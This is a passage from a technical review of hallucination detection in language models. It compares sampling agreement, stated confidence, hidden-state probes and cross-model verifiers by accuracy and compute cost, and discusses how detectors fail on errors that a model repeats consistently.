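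Samples can also differ when the model's first answer is right. If the model repeats a right answer nine times in ten, nine further samples will include at least one different answer 61% of the time. A detector that flags any disagreement therefore raises more false alarms as it draws more samples. With ten responses, it can instead require more disagreement, such as three of the nine further samples differing from the first answer, which isn't possible with two responses.

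### Two responses or eight

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each additional sample adds. Three open-weight reasoning models each answered every question ten times, across 17 mostly multiple-choice tasks. Each response could use up to 60,000 tokens, and the models stated their confidence in each answer. The researchers then repeatedly drew K of the ten responses and averaged the results.

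Agreement is the share of the K responses that give the majority answer. Confidence is the average confidence stated in those majority responses. The combined score is the average of the two. The table shows AUROC × 100, averaged over models and tasks.

| Signal | Responses | Mathematics | STEM without mathematics | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Confidence | 2 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 70.4 |
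| Confidence | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Agreement | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Both | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Both | 5 | 86.8 | 81.5 | 76.4 |
| Both | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

On average, two responses with both signals, confidence and agreement, beat eight responses with either signal alone. In mathematics, a second response raises the score for confidence alone by only 2.1 points, from 71.3 to 73.4, while also checking whether the two answers agree adds 10.8. Six more responses then add 4.2 points in mathematics and about 2 elsewhere.

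Agreement and confidence combine well partly because two answers can only agree or disagree, so most pairs of questions tie on agreement. Confidence then ranks the questions within the agreeing and disagreeing groups. With equal weights, two agreeing responses with an average confidence of 0.6 score 0.80, while two disagreeing ones score 0.73 even at an average confidence of 0.95. In STEM, agreement's AUROC of 66.6 means that the responses disagreed 33 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong (0.5 + 0.332/2 = 0.666). Del and colleagues found that the exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals had some weight.

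The mathematics average overstates the gain because one of its three tasks, the AIME competition, has only 60 problems but counts for a third of the average. On the two large tasks, going from one response with confidence to two responses with both signals raises the AUROC by 7.9 points, from 73.7 to 81.6, compared with 12.9 points across all three. Eight responses with confidence alone reach 81.2 on the two large tasks. On some individual tasks, eight responses with one signal did better than two with both. This was true of agreement on AIME and law, and of confidence on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

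The wording of the confidence request also matters. In a separate comparison of prompts, a plain request scored 73.2 in mathematics, while the prompt from the main tests scored 69.4. Del and colleagues also had the model reread its reasoning and rate it in a separate pass. The best version scored 73.8 in mathematics, but the extra pass would be better used to generate a second response.

Both signals come from the model's text, so these results don't show what hidden states would add. A probe could replace stated confidence, and Phillips and colleagues' gains from combining a probe with semantic entropy suggest this might help, but Del and colleagues did not test a probe.

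With several responses, the score also applies to the majority answer rather than the first one. This doesn't change average accuracy with two responses, because picking at random between two different answers is no better than drawing only one. With five or eight, the vote corrects some errors, and most of the remaining errors are ones the model makes more often than not. The figures for five and eight responses may therefore not apply to a system that has already shown its first answer to a user.

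Long reasoning makes agreement between sampled answers less informative per token. Del and colleagues compared long and short reasoning by gpt-oss-20b at equal token budgets. Agreement was a markedly weaker signal with long reasoning in mathematics, physics and psychology.

### Computing cost and waiting time

A detector that draws five extra responses generates about six times as much text, but the user's wait can be less than six times as long. Wang and colleagues timed RACE, their detector that compares reasoning paths, on 100 questions with an 8-billion-parameter model and one graphics processor (GPU).

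| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| One response | 30.91 s |
| The same response and five samples, in one batch | 43.28 s |
| Extracting the reasoning steps | 2.10 s more |
| Calculating RACE's score | 0.82 s more |

The five samples added 40% to the time (the paper gives 40.7%). To produce one token, the GPU must read all of the model's weights from memory, about 16 gigabytes for a model of this size at 16-bit precision. In a batch, it can use one read to produce the next token for all six responses. It still does six times the arithmetic, but on a lightly used machine much of the capacity for that arithmetic would otherwise have been idle.

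The 40% is a fair estimate of the extra waiting time for one user on an idle machine. On a busy server, the extra samples take capacity that would have gone to other users' questions, so the computing used is closer to that of six full responses. A customer who pays for an API by the token also pays for all six.

Scoring can also take a lot of computation. If K answers all have different meanings, semantic entropy needs K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, each in both directions. That is 90 checks for ten answers and 380 for twenty, so doubling the samples roughly quadruples the work. The checks take little computation when the answers are short. SINdex, which compares embeddings instead, took 0.02 seconds per question in Wang and colleagues' test.

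More samples also stopped helping on NQ-Open, where RACE and SINdex both improved up to about 11 responses and then levelled off or declined.

### Seven detectors on long reasoning

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors that need very different amounts of computation. Its questions are about Requests for Comments, the documents that specify how internet protocols work. The responses averaged about 1,600 tokens, most of them reasoning.

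| Detector | What it uses | Accuracy | AUROC × 100 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit entropy | token probabilities | 53.24% | 53.14 | minutes |
| Attention strength | attention patterns | 54.13% | 45.87 | minutes |
| Spectral entropy | patterns in internal signals | 61.59% | 50.14 | minutes |
| HDM2 | a separate hallucination-detection model | 36.67% | 45.47 | minutes |
| CCP | token probabilities and meaning | 43.18% | 41.24 | hours |
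| SelfCheckGPT | several responses | 54.67% | 71.43 | hours |
| Semantic entropy | several responses | 78.95% | 85.23 | days |

Only the two detectors that compare sampled responses did clearly better than chance. CCP took hours and did worse than chance, so a long running time doesn't guarantee a useful score.

The running times are only rough guides. Lu and colleagues used 20 samples and split the responses into sentences, so the time grew with the number of claims. An input of 1,014 tokens could take up to two hours. Scoring only the final answers would be much faster, but it would miss false claims elsewhere in the text.

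The accuracy figures also call for caution because Lu and colleagues kept only questions whose answers met strict agreement thresholds across several generations. Semantic entropy measures the same kind of agreement, so its score could be quite different on unselected questions. None of the three internal signals is a probe trained on labelled answers from this subject, so the table doesn't show that sampling beats a good probe.

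### Stopping when the answers agree

A detector can draw a few responses and continue only if they differ. Suppose it draws three and continues to ten if they don't all match. If each later response repeats the first answer with probability 0.9, the detector draws 4.3 responses on average instead of ten.

Stopping when the first few samples agree saves samples on the same questions where repeated errors go undetected. If the first answer is wrong, two further samples both repeat it 81% of the time, whereas nine further samples all repeat it only 39% of the time. Stopping at the first disagreement instead would lose nothing for a detector that flags any difference, but it saves few samples when most answers are stable.

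*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) lists several methods that stop sampling early. One uses simple rules, another trains a scorer of reasoning quality, and the Martingale Majority Certificate applies a statistical stopping rule. These methods come from research on voting, which aims to find the model's most common answer with fewer samples, whereas a hallucination detector has to determine whether that answer is true.

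Sakai and colleagues' results show that even broad agreement can leave many errors. They drew 128 responses from Qwen3-1.7B to each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and divided them into 16 groups of eight. On about 3,930 questions, at least 12 groups chose the same letter. Their accuracy figures imply that this letter was wrong about a third of the time. The model is small, the temperature was high (1.5), and a group can choose a letter that fewer than half of its responses gave. A stronger model should do better.

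*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a more careful rule, which adds samples until the estimate of semantic entropy is good enough. It uses the probability of each sampled answer, which the model computes anyway. If the sentence "It happens in summer" has a probability of 0.97, all other responses share the remaining 0.03, and more samples would add little information. The rule requires access to token probabilities. It makes estimating entropy more efficient, but it doesn't make low entropy a better sign of truth.

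Any rule that waits for the first answers before requesting more also loses some of the benefit of batching. At the speeds in Wang and colleagues' test, a second round would add at least another 30 seconds or so, while five samples in the first batch added only 12 seconds. This delay makes early stopping better suited to overnight jobs than to live conversations.

### Sampling only the doubtful answers

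Another option is to first give every answer a score that takes little compute, then sample only where that score is inconclusive. The detector flags the riskiest answers, accepts the safest and draws more responses for those in between. Sampling the riskiest answers too would waste money if the system will flag them regardless.

The screening score, which takes little compute, can come from a probe, from token probabilities or from the confidence figure in the answer. Any error that scores below the lower threshold passes without further checks. For example, if the model states 99% confidence in "summer" and the system accepts everything above 95%, it never samples that question. The screen therefore needs a signal other than the model's own certainty, which favours a probe trained on answers marked correct or incorrect. The same screen can also select which answers to send to a second model.

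### Training a probe to predict disagreement

*Semantic Entropy Probes* replaces the samples with a prediction of what they would show:

1. Sample several answers to each training question and calculate their semantic entropy.
2. Choose a threshold and label each question as high or low entropy.
3. Record the hidden states from a single response to each question.
4. Train a linear probe to predict the label from those hidden states.

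The detector needs only one response to each new question. Nobody has to mark training answers as right or wrong, because the labels come from the samples. If training uses ten samples per question, the system saves as many responses as training required once it has handled roughly as many new questions as it was trained on.

Hidden states from the middle to late layers predicted semantic entropy well across several models and tasks. They did so even at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A system could use this early prediction to decide how many responses to request in one batch, which avoids the delay of sampling in rounds. Like Phillips and colleagues' probe, this prediction would score the question, not the answer.

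The probe also inherits the weaknesses of the score it predicts. If the model answers "summer" every time, the training label is "low entropy", and even a perfect probe will classify the answer as safe. Predicting the score also loses some accuracy. *SEReDeEP* (2025) reports a loss of about 10% of precision, a figure it takes from earlier work.

*ShED-HD* (2025) uses the term "accuracy probes" for probes that predict errors directly. These probes can learn to recognise repeated mistakes, and they did better than semantic entropy probes on questions like those in their training data. They need answers marked right or wrong, so the choice between the two types depends on whether the builder can get reliable marks for the intended subject.

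Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, used text matching and a judge model to reduce the work of labeling answers. They trained five probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. The probes took 1.55 to 6.66 milliseconds per answer, while generating and checking an answer took about 4.3 seconds, so even the slowest probe added less than 0.2% to the time.

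The training data is more of a burden, because storing 96 token positions from all 32 layers takes about 25 megabytes per answer, or roughly 375 gigabytes for 15,000 answers. Saving one token position from one layer would take 8 kilobytes per answer. Salehmohamed and colleagues tested one model on one dataset, SQuAD 2.0, where an answer counts as a hallucination if the supplied passage doesn't support it. Their probes may not work as well on questions without a passage.

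CES, which Villani and colleagues compute from the mean and maximum entropy of an answer's tokens, is another substitute when only token probabilities are available. On GPT-4o-mini, it beat both versions of semantic entropy, with and without token probabilities, on all eight of their datasets. On biomedical questions, for example, CES had an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.636 for the better version of semantic entropy. CES can also use unmarked answers as its reference, with almost identical results.

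CES loses power on answers shorter than ten tokens, and it can't detect errors that the model writes with the same low entropy as correct answers. Villani and colleagues calculated the AUROC on the same 500 answers they used to build the reference distribution. This probably matters little, because the reference only rescales two entropy values, but a test on new answers would show whether it does.

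### A budget for 1,000 questions

An invented example makes it possible to compare these options. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, with the same mix of unstable and stable errors as above:

| Answers | Number | Chance that another sample repeats the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right and always repeated | 600 | 1 |
| Right and less stable | 200 | 0.8 |
| Wrong and unstable | 80 | 0.5 |
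| Wrong and fairly stable | 60 | 0.9 |
| Wrong and always repeated | 60 | 1 |

The builder also has a probe that flags half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 82. We assume the probe's score is unrelated to how often the model repeats an answer, among right answers and wrong answers separately.

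A plan can catch more errors just by flagging more answers. For comparison, the last column shows how many errors the probe alone would catch if the builder lowered its threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the plan.

| Plan | Responses | Errors flagged | False alarms | Errors flagged by the probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response each, with the probe | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
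| The probe, then four more responses for 190 doubtful answers | 1,760 | 124 | 101 | 111 |
| Two responses each, with the probe | 2,000 | 123 | 116 | 118 |
| Three each, ten if they differ, with the probe | 4,000 | 130 | 110 | 115 |
| Ten responses each, with the probe | 10,000 | 138 | 127 | 122 |
| Ten responses each, without the probe | 10,000 | 76 | 52 | 82 |

If a plan includes a probe, it flags an answer when either the probe or the samples give a warning. With up to five responses, any answer that differs from the first counts as a warning; with ten, at least three of the other nine must differ from the first. The 190 doubtful answers are those just below the probe's threshold, and 50 of them are errors.

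Resampling only the doubtful answers finds 13 more errors than lowering the probe's threshold would, and takes 760 extra responses. Sampling ten responses to every question finds 16 more errors than lowering the threshold, but takes 9,000 extra responses. Stopping after three matching answers reduces that to about 3,000 and still finds 15 more. Sampling only two responses to every question finds just five more, because a single disagreement is weak evidence when many right answers also vary.

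Even sampling ten responses per question does slightly worse than using the probe alone, mainly because sampling can't reveal the 60 errors that the model always repeats. Under the assumptions here, the probe catches 30 of them. If it reacts mainly to the model's uncertainty, it will catch fewer, and every plan that includes it will do worse.

At 1,600 tokens per response, sampling ten responses to each of 1,000 questions takes 16 million tokens, while sampling only the doubtful answers takes 2.8 million. At $2 per million tokens, the first plan costs $32 and the second about $6. A person who spends two minutes on each flagged answer needs 8.8 hours for the first and 7.5 hours for the second. When people review the flags, their time costs more than the samples, so ten responses per question can be worth paying for if a missed error is expensive. In a live service that handles millions of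 questions and withholds flagged answers automatically, the extra responses are a much larger share of the cost, which favours sampling only the doubtful answers.

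## Errors that every sample repeats

The budget for 1,000 questions included 60 wrong answers that the model repeated every time, so extra samples could never contradict them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors and all other wrong answers inconsistent errors. They tested how well several detectors find each kind.

### A definition that depends on the settings

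Tan and colleagues sort errors in four steps:

1. The model answers each question once at a temperature of 0, and a judge model compares the answer with a reference.
2. For each wrong answer, the model generates 15 more responses at a temperature of 0.5.
3. An NLI model compares the 16 responses in pairs and tests whether they entail each other.
4. If all 16 have the same meaning, the error is self-consistent.

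Whether an error is self-consistent in a test depends on the temperature and the number of samples. Suppose the model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one, "summer", a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, that probability rises to 0.988. The chance that 15 samples all say "summer" is then 83%, compared with 21% at a temperature of 1. With 100 samples at 0.5, that chance falls to 29%.

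The grouping also depends on an NLI model, which compares the meanings of the sixteen responses in 120 pairs. A single mistake by the NLI model moves an error into the inconsistent group, so some errors that the language model repeats in different words probably end up there.

### Larger models still make them

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors as models grow.

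One plausible reason is that larger models guess less. When a larger model gives the same answer every time to a question on which a small model's guesses varied, that answer is usually right but sometimes wrong, and these new repeated errors replace the ones the larger model corrects. Wrong reference answers could also contribute, because improving a model doesn't bring its answers closer to a wrong reference. Tan and colleagues checked 300 labels by hand and disagreed with one, but they appear to have checked whether the judge compared answers with the references correctly, not whether the references were right.

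More recent results also show that models can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with its majority answer, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but the majority answer was right 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52% for mini. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

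Some of that agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of them. Shuffling is a simple way to expose some repeated errors in multiple-choice tests, but it also turns some right answers into wrong ones, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 46% to 39%.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a fixed preference for certain answers explains why wrong samples agree. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from some of its runs, then simulated independent draws to predict the agreement in another run. For five open-weight models, the simulations reproduced almost all the agreement behind wrong majorities, which suggests that each extra sample was in effect another draw from the same skewed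 distribution.

For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59 to 78% on AIME. The rest may come from differences between the participants' prompts, since Zhang and colleagues used Ding's data for this model.

### What the detectors still find

The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B. Each test combines right answers with only one kind of error.

| Detector | SciQ: inconsistent | SciQ: self-consistent | TriviaQA: inconsistent | TriviaQA: self-consistent |
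|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| The model's own true-or-false verdict | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Semantic entropy's failure follows almost directly from how these errors are defined. If every error has zero entropy and a share v of the right answers has more, the AUROC is 0.5 − v/2, so it falls to 0.46 when only 8% of right answers vary. The definition also inflates the 0.88, because every error in that group shows some variation. On a set with equal numbers of both kinds of error, the AUROC would be about 0.67.

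Wrong answers often have zero entropy, which is when all the samples have the same meaning. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers with zero entropy are wrong.

The probe's results are more informative because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't determine what the hidden states contain. Across four models and both datasets, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones. Hidden states therefore carry some signal about self-consistent errors, for which agreement between samples carries none, but less than they carry about inconsistent errors.

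These figures may overstate how well an ordinary detector would do, because Tan and colleagues trained the probe for self-consistent errors on examples of those errors. A probe trained mostly on inconsistent errors could do worse. Building a training set of self-consistent errors also requires many samples for every wrong answer.

A better formula for measuring agreement between samples would add little. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict errors from the full table of entailment scores between ten samples, but the best existing disagreement scores did nearly as well. Adding a second model's answers improved the network's predictions, even when that model was weaker than the first.

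### A second model that reads the answer

In Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe, a second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer without generating any text, and a separate probe scores the verifier's hidden state. The detector's error score is a weighted sum of the two probes' scores, with weight λ for the verifier's probe and 1 − λ for the first model's. They chose λ in steps of 0.05, using validation questions.

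For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, with Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Across the four models and two datasets, the gains were 1.5 to 8.2 points when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and 5 to 10 points when they were trained on one and tested on the other. The smallest gain came from using Qwen2.5-14B to check Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family.

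Tan and colleagues also compared verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, where the model's own probe scored 0.825:

| Verifier | λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With the two large verifiers, adding the first model's hidden states improved the score by half a point or not at all. Even probes on the 3-billion-parameter verifiers, which hadn't written the answers, performed nearly as well as the probe on the first model. Much of what a probe detects may therefore be how plausible an answer looks to a language model, rather than a trace of how the first model produced it. A verifier's probe should also work on answers from a proprietary model, since the verifier needs only the text of the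 answers.

### How often models make the same mistake

A second model helps less if it has learned the same falsehood. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

That figure depends on how often the larger model, Llama, is also wrong and how often it then gives the same wrong answer as Qwen. If Llama were wrong on a fifth of these questions and gave Qwen's answer on half of those, the overlap would be 10%. A low overlap can therefore reflect Llama's accuracy more than any difference between the two models' mistakes.

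*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the second part on two public leaderboards. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions.

| Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from 71 models, four options | 60% | 33% |
| Pairs from 349 models, three to ten options | 42% | 13% |
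| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% (10 of 15) | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% (6 of 12) | 27% |

Ding's samples are very small, and the result for Opus is not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues have much stronger evidence. They also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when the models come from different companies.

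All these tests are multiple-choice, so they probably overstate the problem for open questions. Every model is given a tempting wrong option and few others to choose from. Faulty answer keys also inflate the figures. In one of Ding's questions, all four models chose D while the key listed B.

A builder can measure how often two models make the same errors before choosing one to verify the other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) pairs each of five sampled answers from one model with each of five from another, and counts the pairs, out of 25, in which both models give the same wrong answer.

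Correlations between numerical errors are harder to use. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But if the error is the forecast minus the outcome, three forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on every question.

Shared errors harm a majority vote more than they harm a detector. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so about 90% of the vote's errors had at least one model dissenting with the right answer. A detector can treat that dissent as a warning, although one dissenter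 among 15 will also be common when the majority is right.

### Which answers to send to the second model

Generating answers with a second model can be expensive. By Xue and colleagues' estimate, checking a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter verifier adds ten times the computation of sampling the first model alone. Their two-stage method therefore uses the verifier for only some questions:

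1. Sample ten answers from the first model and calculate their average disagreement.
2. If the disagreement is below a lower threshold, accept the answer.
3. If it is above an upper threshold, flag the answer.
4. If it is in between, sample ten answers from the verifier and flag the answer if the two models disagree enough.

Step 2 accepts errors that the first model repeats in every sample. Xue and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Nine of its ten answers named Elkie Brooks and one named Chris Rea, the correct answer. The verifier, Mixtral-8x7B, named Rea all ten times. The disagreement was 0.183 within Llama's answers and 0.922 between the two models. If Llama's tenth answer had also been Brooks, its own disagreement would have been close to zero and its disagreement with Mixtral close to 1. The rule would then have been least likely to consult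 Mixtral, even though Mixtral's evidence would have been at its strongest.

Xue and colleagues argue that very consistent answers are "likely—though not guaranteed" to be right, so if only some questions can be checked, they should be those where the first model's samples leave more doubt. Their results partly support this. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, checking 40 to 49% of the questions gave 70% of the largest possible improvement in AUROC (0.07 to 0.10), but reaching 95% of that improvement required checking 72 to 87% of them.

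The thresholds come from labelled questions, so a builder could set the lower one to zero and send unanimous answers to the verifier as well. But if the verifier can check only 40% of the answers, the rule would then have to flag the other 60% unchecked.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) dispute the middle-range rule in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They subtract the disagreement within one model's answers from its disagreement with other models. This gap separated wrong answers from right ones best when the model's own answers disagreed little. Even among the most consistent 5% of answers, the wrong ones had a significantly larger gap.

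That analysis pooled ten tasks, so easy tasks on which the models agree may account for some of the separation. But comparing models also helped within individual datasets. Hamidieh and colleagues found that taking two samples from each of five models, rather than ten from one model, raised the average AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA. The gain was smaller on TruthfulQA, which they attribute to correct answers that are worded differently. TruthfulQA also tests common misconceptions, so errors shared across models could also explain the smaller gain.

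A probe can help choose which unanimous answers to check. In the budget for 1,000 questions, the model gave the same answer in every sample for 660 questions, and 600 of those answers were right and 60 wrong. Suppose a second model contradicts 80% of those wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, regardless of the probe's score. The table is based on Tan and colleagues' AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.87 for the two kinds of probe, with the scores for right and wrong answers assumed to follow bell curves of equal width and each probe set to flag 10% of the right answers.

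| Check on the 660 unanimous answers | Work for the second model | Errors flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them all, as in the two-stage rule | none | 0 | 0 |
| The first model's probe | none | 27 | 60 |
| The cross-model probe | reads 660 answers | 37 | 60 |
| The first model's probe, then the second model | answers 87 questions | 21 | 6 |
| The second model for every question | answers 660 questions | 48 | 60 |

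Asking the second model about only the 87 answers that the probe flags, instead of all 660, finds fewer than half as many errors, but it raises a tenth as many false alarms and requires 13% as many questions. The cross-model probe finds more errors, and reading an existing answer usually takes much less time than generating a new one. If the second model shared more of the first model's errors and so contradicted only 60% of the wrong answers, the error counts in the last two rows would fall to 16 and 36.

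### When a detector needs an outside source

If two models disagree about a question with a single right answer, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Llama's and Mixtral's answers about the song are both fluent and consistent. A record of the original 1978 release can settle the question, whereas asking another model would only show how many models agree.

An outside source, such as the statute for a legal question, is also necessary when the models share a false belief, because they may not disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability must come from better individual models or from grounding (basing answers on supplied documents) rather than from consensus.

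Other questions require information that no model has, such as yesterday's exchange rate or a clause in a private contract. Several models may still produce the same plausible figure. Some questions have no answer at all. Bera and colleagues say BEACON did poorly on SQuAD 2.0 because Mistral-7B consistently invents answers to unanswerable questions. A probe may detect that kind of question, but confirming that the answer is missing requires the relevant document.

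The source also has to be independent of the mistake. A web page that repeats the myth about summer would confirm the model's answer, whereas an astronomical almanac gives the date when the Earth is closest to the Sun.

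## Testing whether the extra evidence helps

A new detector often differs from its baselines in several ways at once. It may generate more text, read hidden states and train on labeled answers that the baselines did not have. Song and colleagues' ablation, for example, did not compare detectors that generate the same amount of text. Running four versions of one detector can separate the effect of more paths from the effect of hidden states.

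### Four versions of one detector

| | Text only | Text and hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| One path | A | B |
| Several paths | C | D |

All four versions judge the same answer, such as "summer" for the question about the Earth and the Sun. Suppose the model writes it in a response of 1,600 tokens, and each version then gets 6,400 more tokens for checking. In A and B, the model continues the original path and rechecks its own steps. In C and D, it starts again four times without seeing the first response. A gets the extra tokens because C could otherwise beat it just by using five times as much text. A builder should also run A and B without the extra tokens, because those setups are the easiest to run in a live service.

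The text-only versions, A and C, also need training. They can use a small classifier over features such as stated confidence, agreement and answer length, fitted to the same labelled answers as the probe in B and D. Otherwise, the difference between A and B would partly reflect B's training on labels.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| A and B | What hidden states add to one path |
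| A and C | What fresh paths add beyond a longer single path |
| C and D | What hidden states add when there are several paths |
| B and D | What fresh paths add to a detector that already reads hidden states |

If signal scarcity is the obstacle, hidden states should be worth more when there are several paths to check them against. But a simple comparison of AUROC gains can hide this, because each further point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. Suppose A scores 70, B 78 and C 77. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, each AUROC (as a fraction) corresponds to a separation d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If hidden states and fresh paths also supply independent evidence, then

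d_D² = d_B² + d_C² − d_A²

This gives D a score of about 82. Adding hidden states raises the score by eight points with one path but only five with several, even though they carry the same amount of evidence in both cases. Only a score clearly above 82 would suggest that the two kinds of evidence help more together than separately.

### Results to report separately

An average over all errors can hide a detector's failure on self-consistent ones, so results should be reported separately for self-consistent and inconsistent errors, using Tan and colleagues' distinction. The samples used to sort the errors should be different from those the detector uses, because otherwise agreement between samples fails by definition as a signal for self-consistent errors. There may also be few self-consistent errors. With 60 of them and 800 right answers, an AUROC of 75 is uncertain by about seven points.

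Factual and mathematical questions also need separate results, and scores can vary widely even within one subject. For Qwen3-14B in *OpenHalDet*, the SAPLMA probe scored 60.14 on GSM8K and 94.22 on SVAMP, although both contain school-level word problems. The SVAMP test set probably contained very few errors. Nearly all the scores for that model and dataset are multiples of 1/675, which is consistent with 5 errors and 135 right answers.

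The most demanding test uses a dataset that the detector never saw in training. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained probes on English questions and tested them in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The probes transferred poorly, even though many of the questions were translations asking for the same kinds of facts. Adding training examples in the target language reduced the problem.

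### Learning which questions are hard

A probe can score well without learning anything about whether a particular answer is true. If a model answers most geography questions correctly but gets many sports questions wrong, a probe that detects sports questions will find many errors. It will also give high error scores to correct answers about sport.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, published in September 2025, measured how far such shortcuts can go:

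1. Llama-3-8B answered questions from several datasets, and the researchers marked each answer right or wrong.
2. A separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters turned each question into a vector. It saw neither Llama's answer nor its hidden states.
3. A classifier learned to predict from that vector whether Llama's answer was right.
4. The researchers compared this classifier with a probe on Llama's own hidden state, recorded just before it answered.

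The question alone gave an AUROC of 66.67 to 82.61 across six datasets. The highest figure came from ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, on which Llama got nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others. Seo and colleagues then divided ParaRel so that no domain appeared in both the training and the test questions:

| Predictor | Same domains | Unseen domains |
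|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 82.61 | 57.55 |
| Probe on Llama's hidden state | 88.76 | 70.34 |

Most of the probe's apparent skill on the original split could therefore have come from the question alone. The probe's advantage over the question alone grew from 6 points on that split to 13 on unseen domains. Seo and colleagues infer that the probe uses more of the model's own information once the shortcuts are gone. That is doubtful, because the same evidence raises AUROC less when the starting score is higher. By the bell-curve calculation above, independent evidence that raises AUROC from 57.55 to 70.34, as on unseen domains, would raise the original split's 82.61 only to about 86, and the probe reached 88.76 there.

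A much simpler signal did better on unseen domains. The researchers told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens as a confidence score. This reached 73.12, and combining it with the probe gave 76.09.

Other shortcuts come from the format of the questions and from incomplete answer keys. The answer to a yes-or-no question is easier to guess than the answer to an open one. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn that answers to questions about people's fields tend to be marked wrong.

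This experiment predicts errors before the model answers, but the same control works for a detector that reads the answer. Developers can train a classifier on the questions alone and report its score beside the detector's. Knowing which questions are hard still helps if users keep asking the same mix of questions, but it may stop helping when the mix changes.

A stricter test compares answers to the same question. The builder samples ten answers to each question, keeps the questions with both right and wrong answers, and measures how often a wrong answer gets a higher error score than a right one. Anything the detector has learned about the question alone cancels out, so a detector that uses only the question scores 50. Semantic entropy always scores 50 because it gives every answer to a question the same score. The test leaves out self-consistent errors, since those questions have no right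 answers in the sample.

### When the labels are wrong

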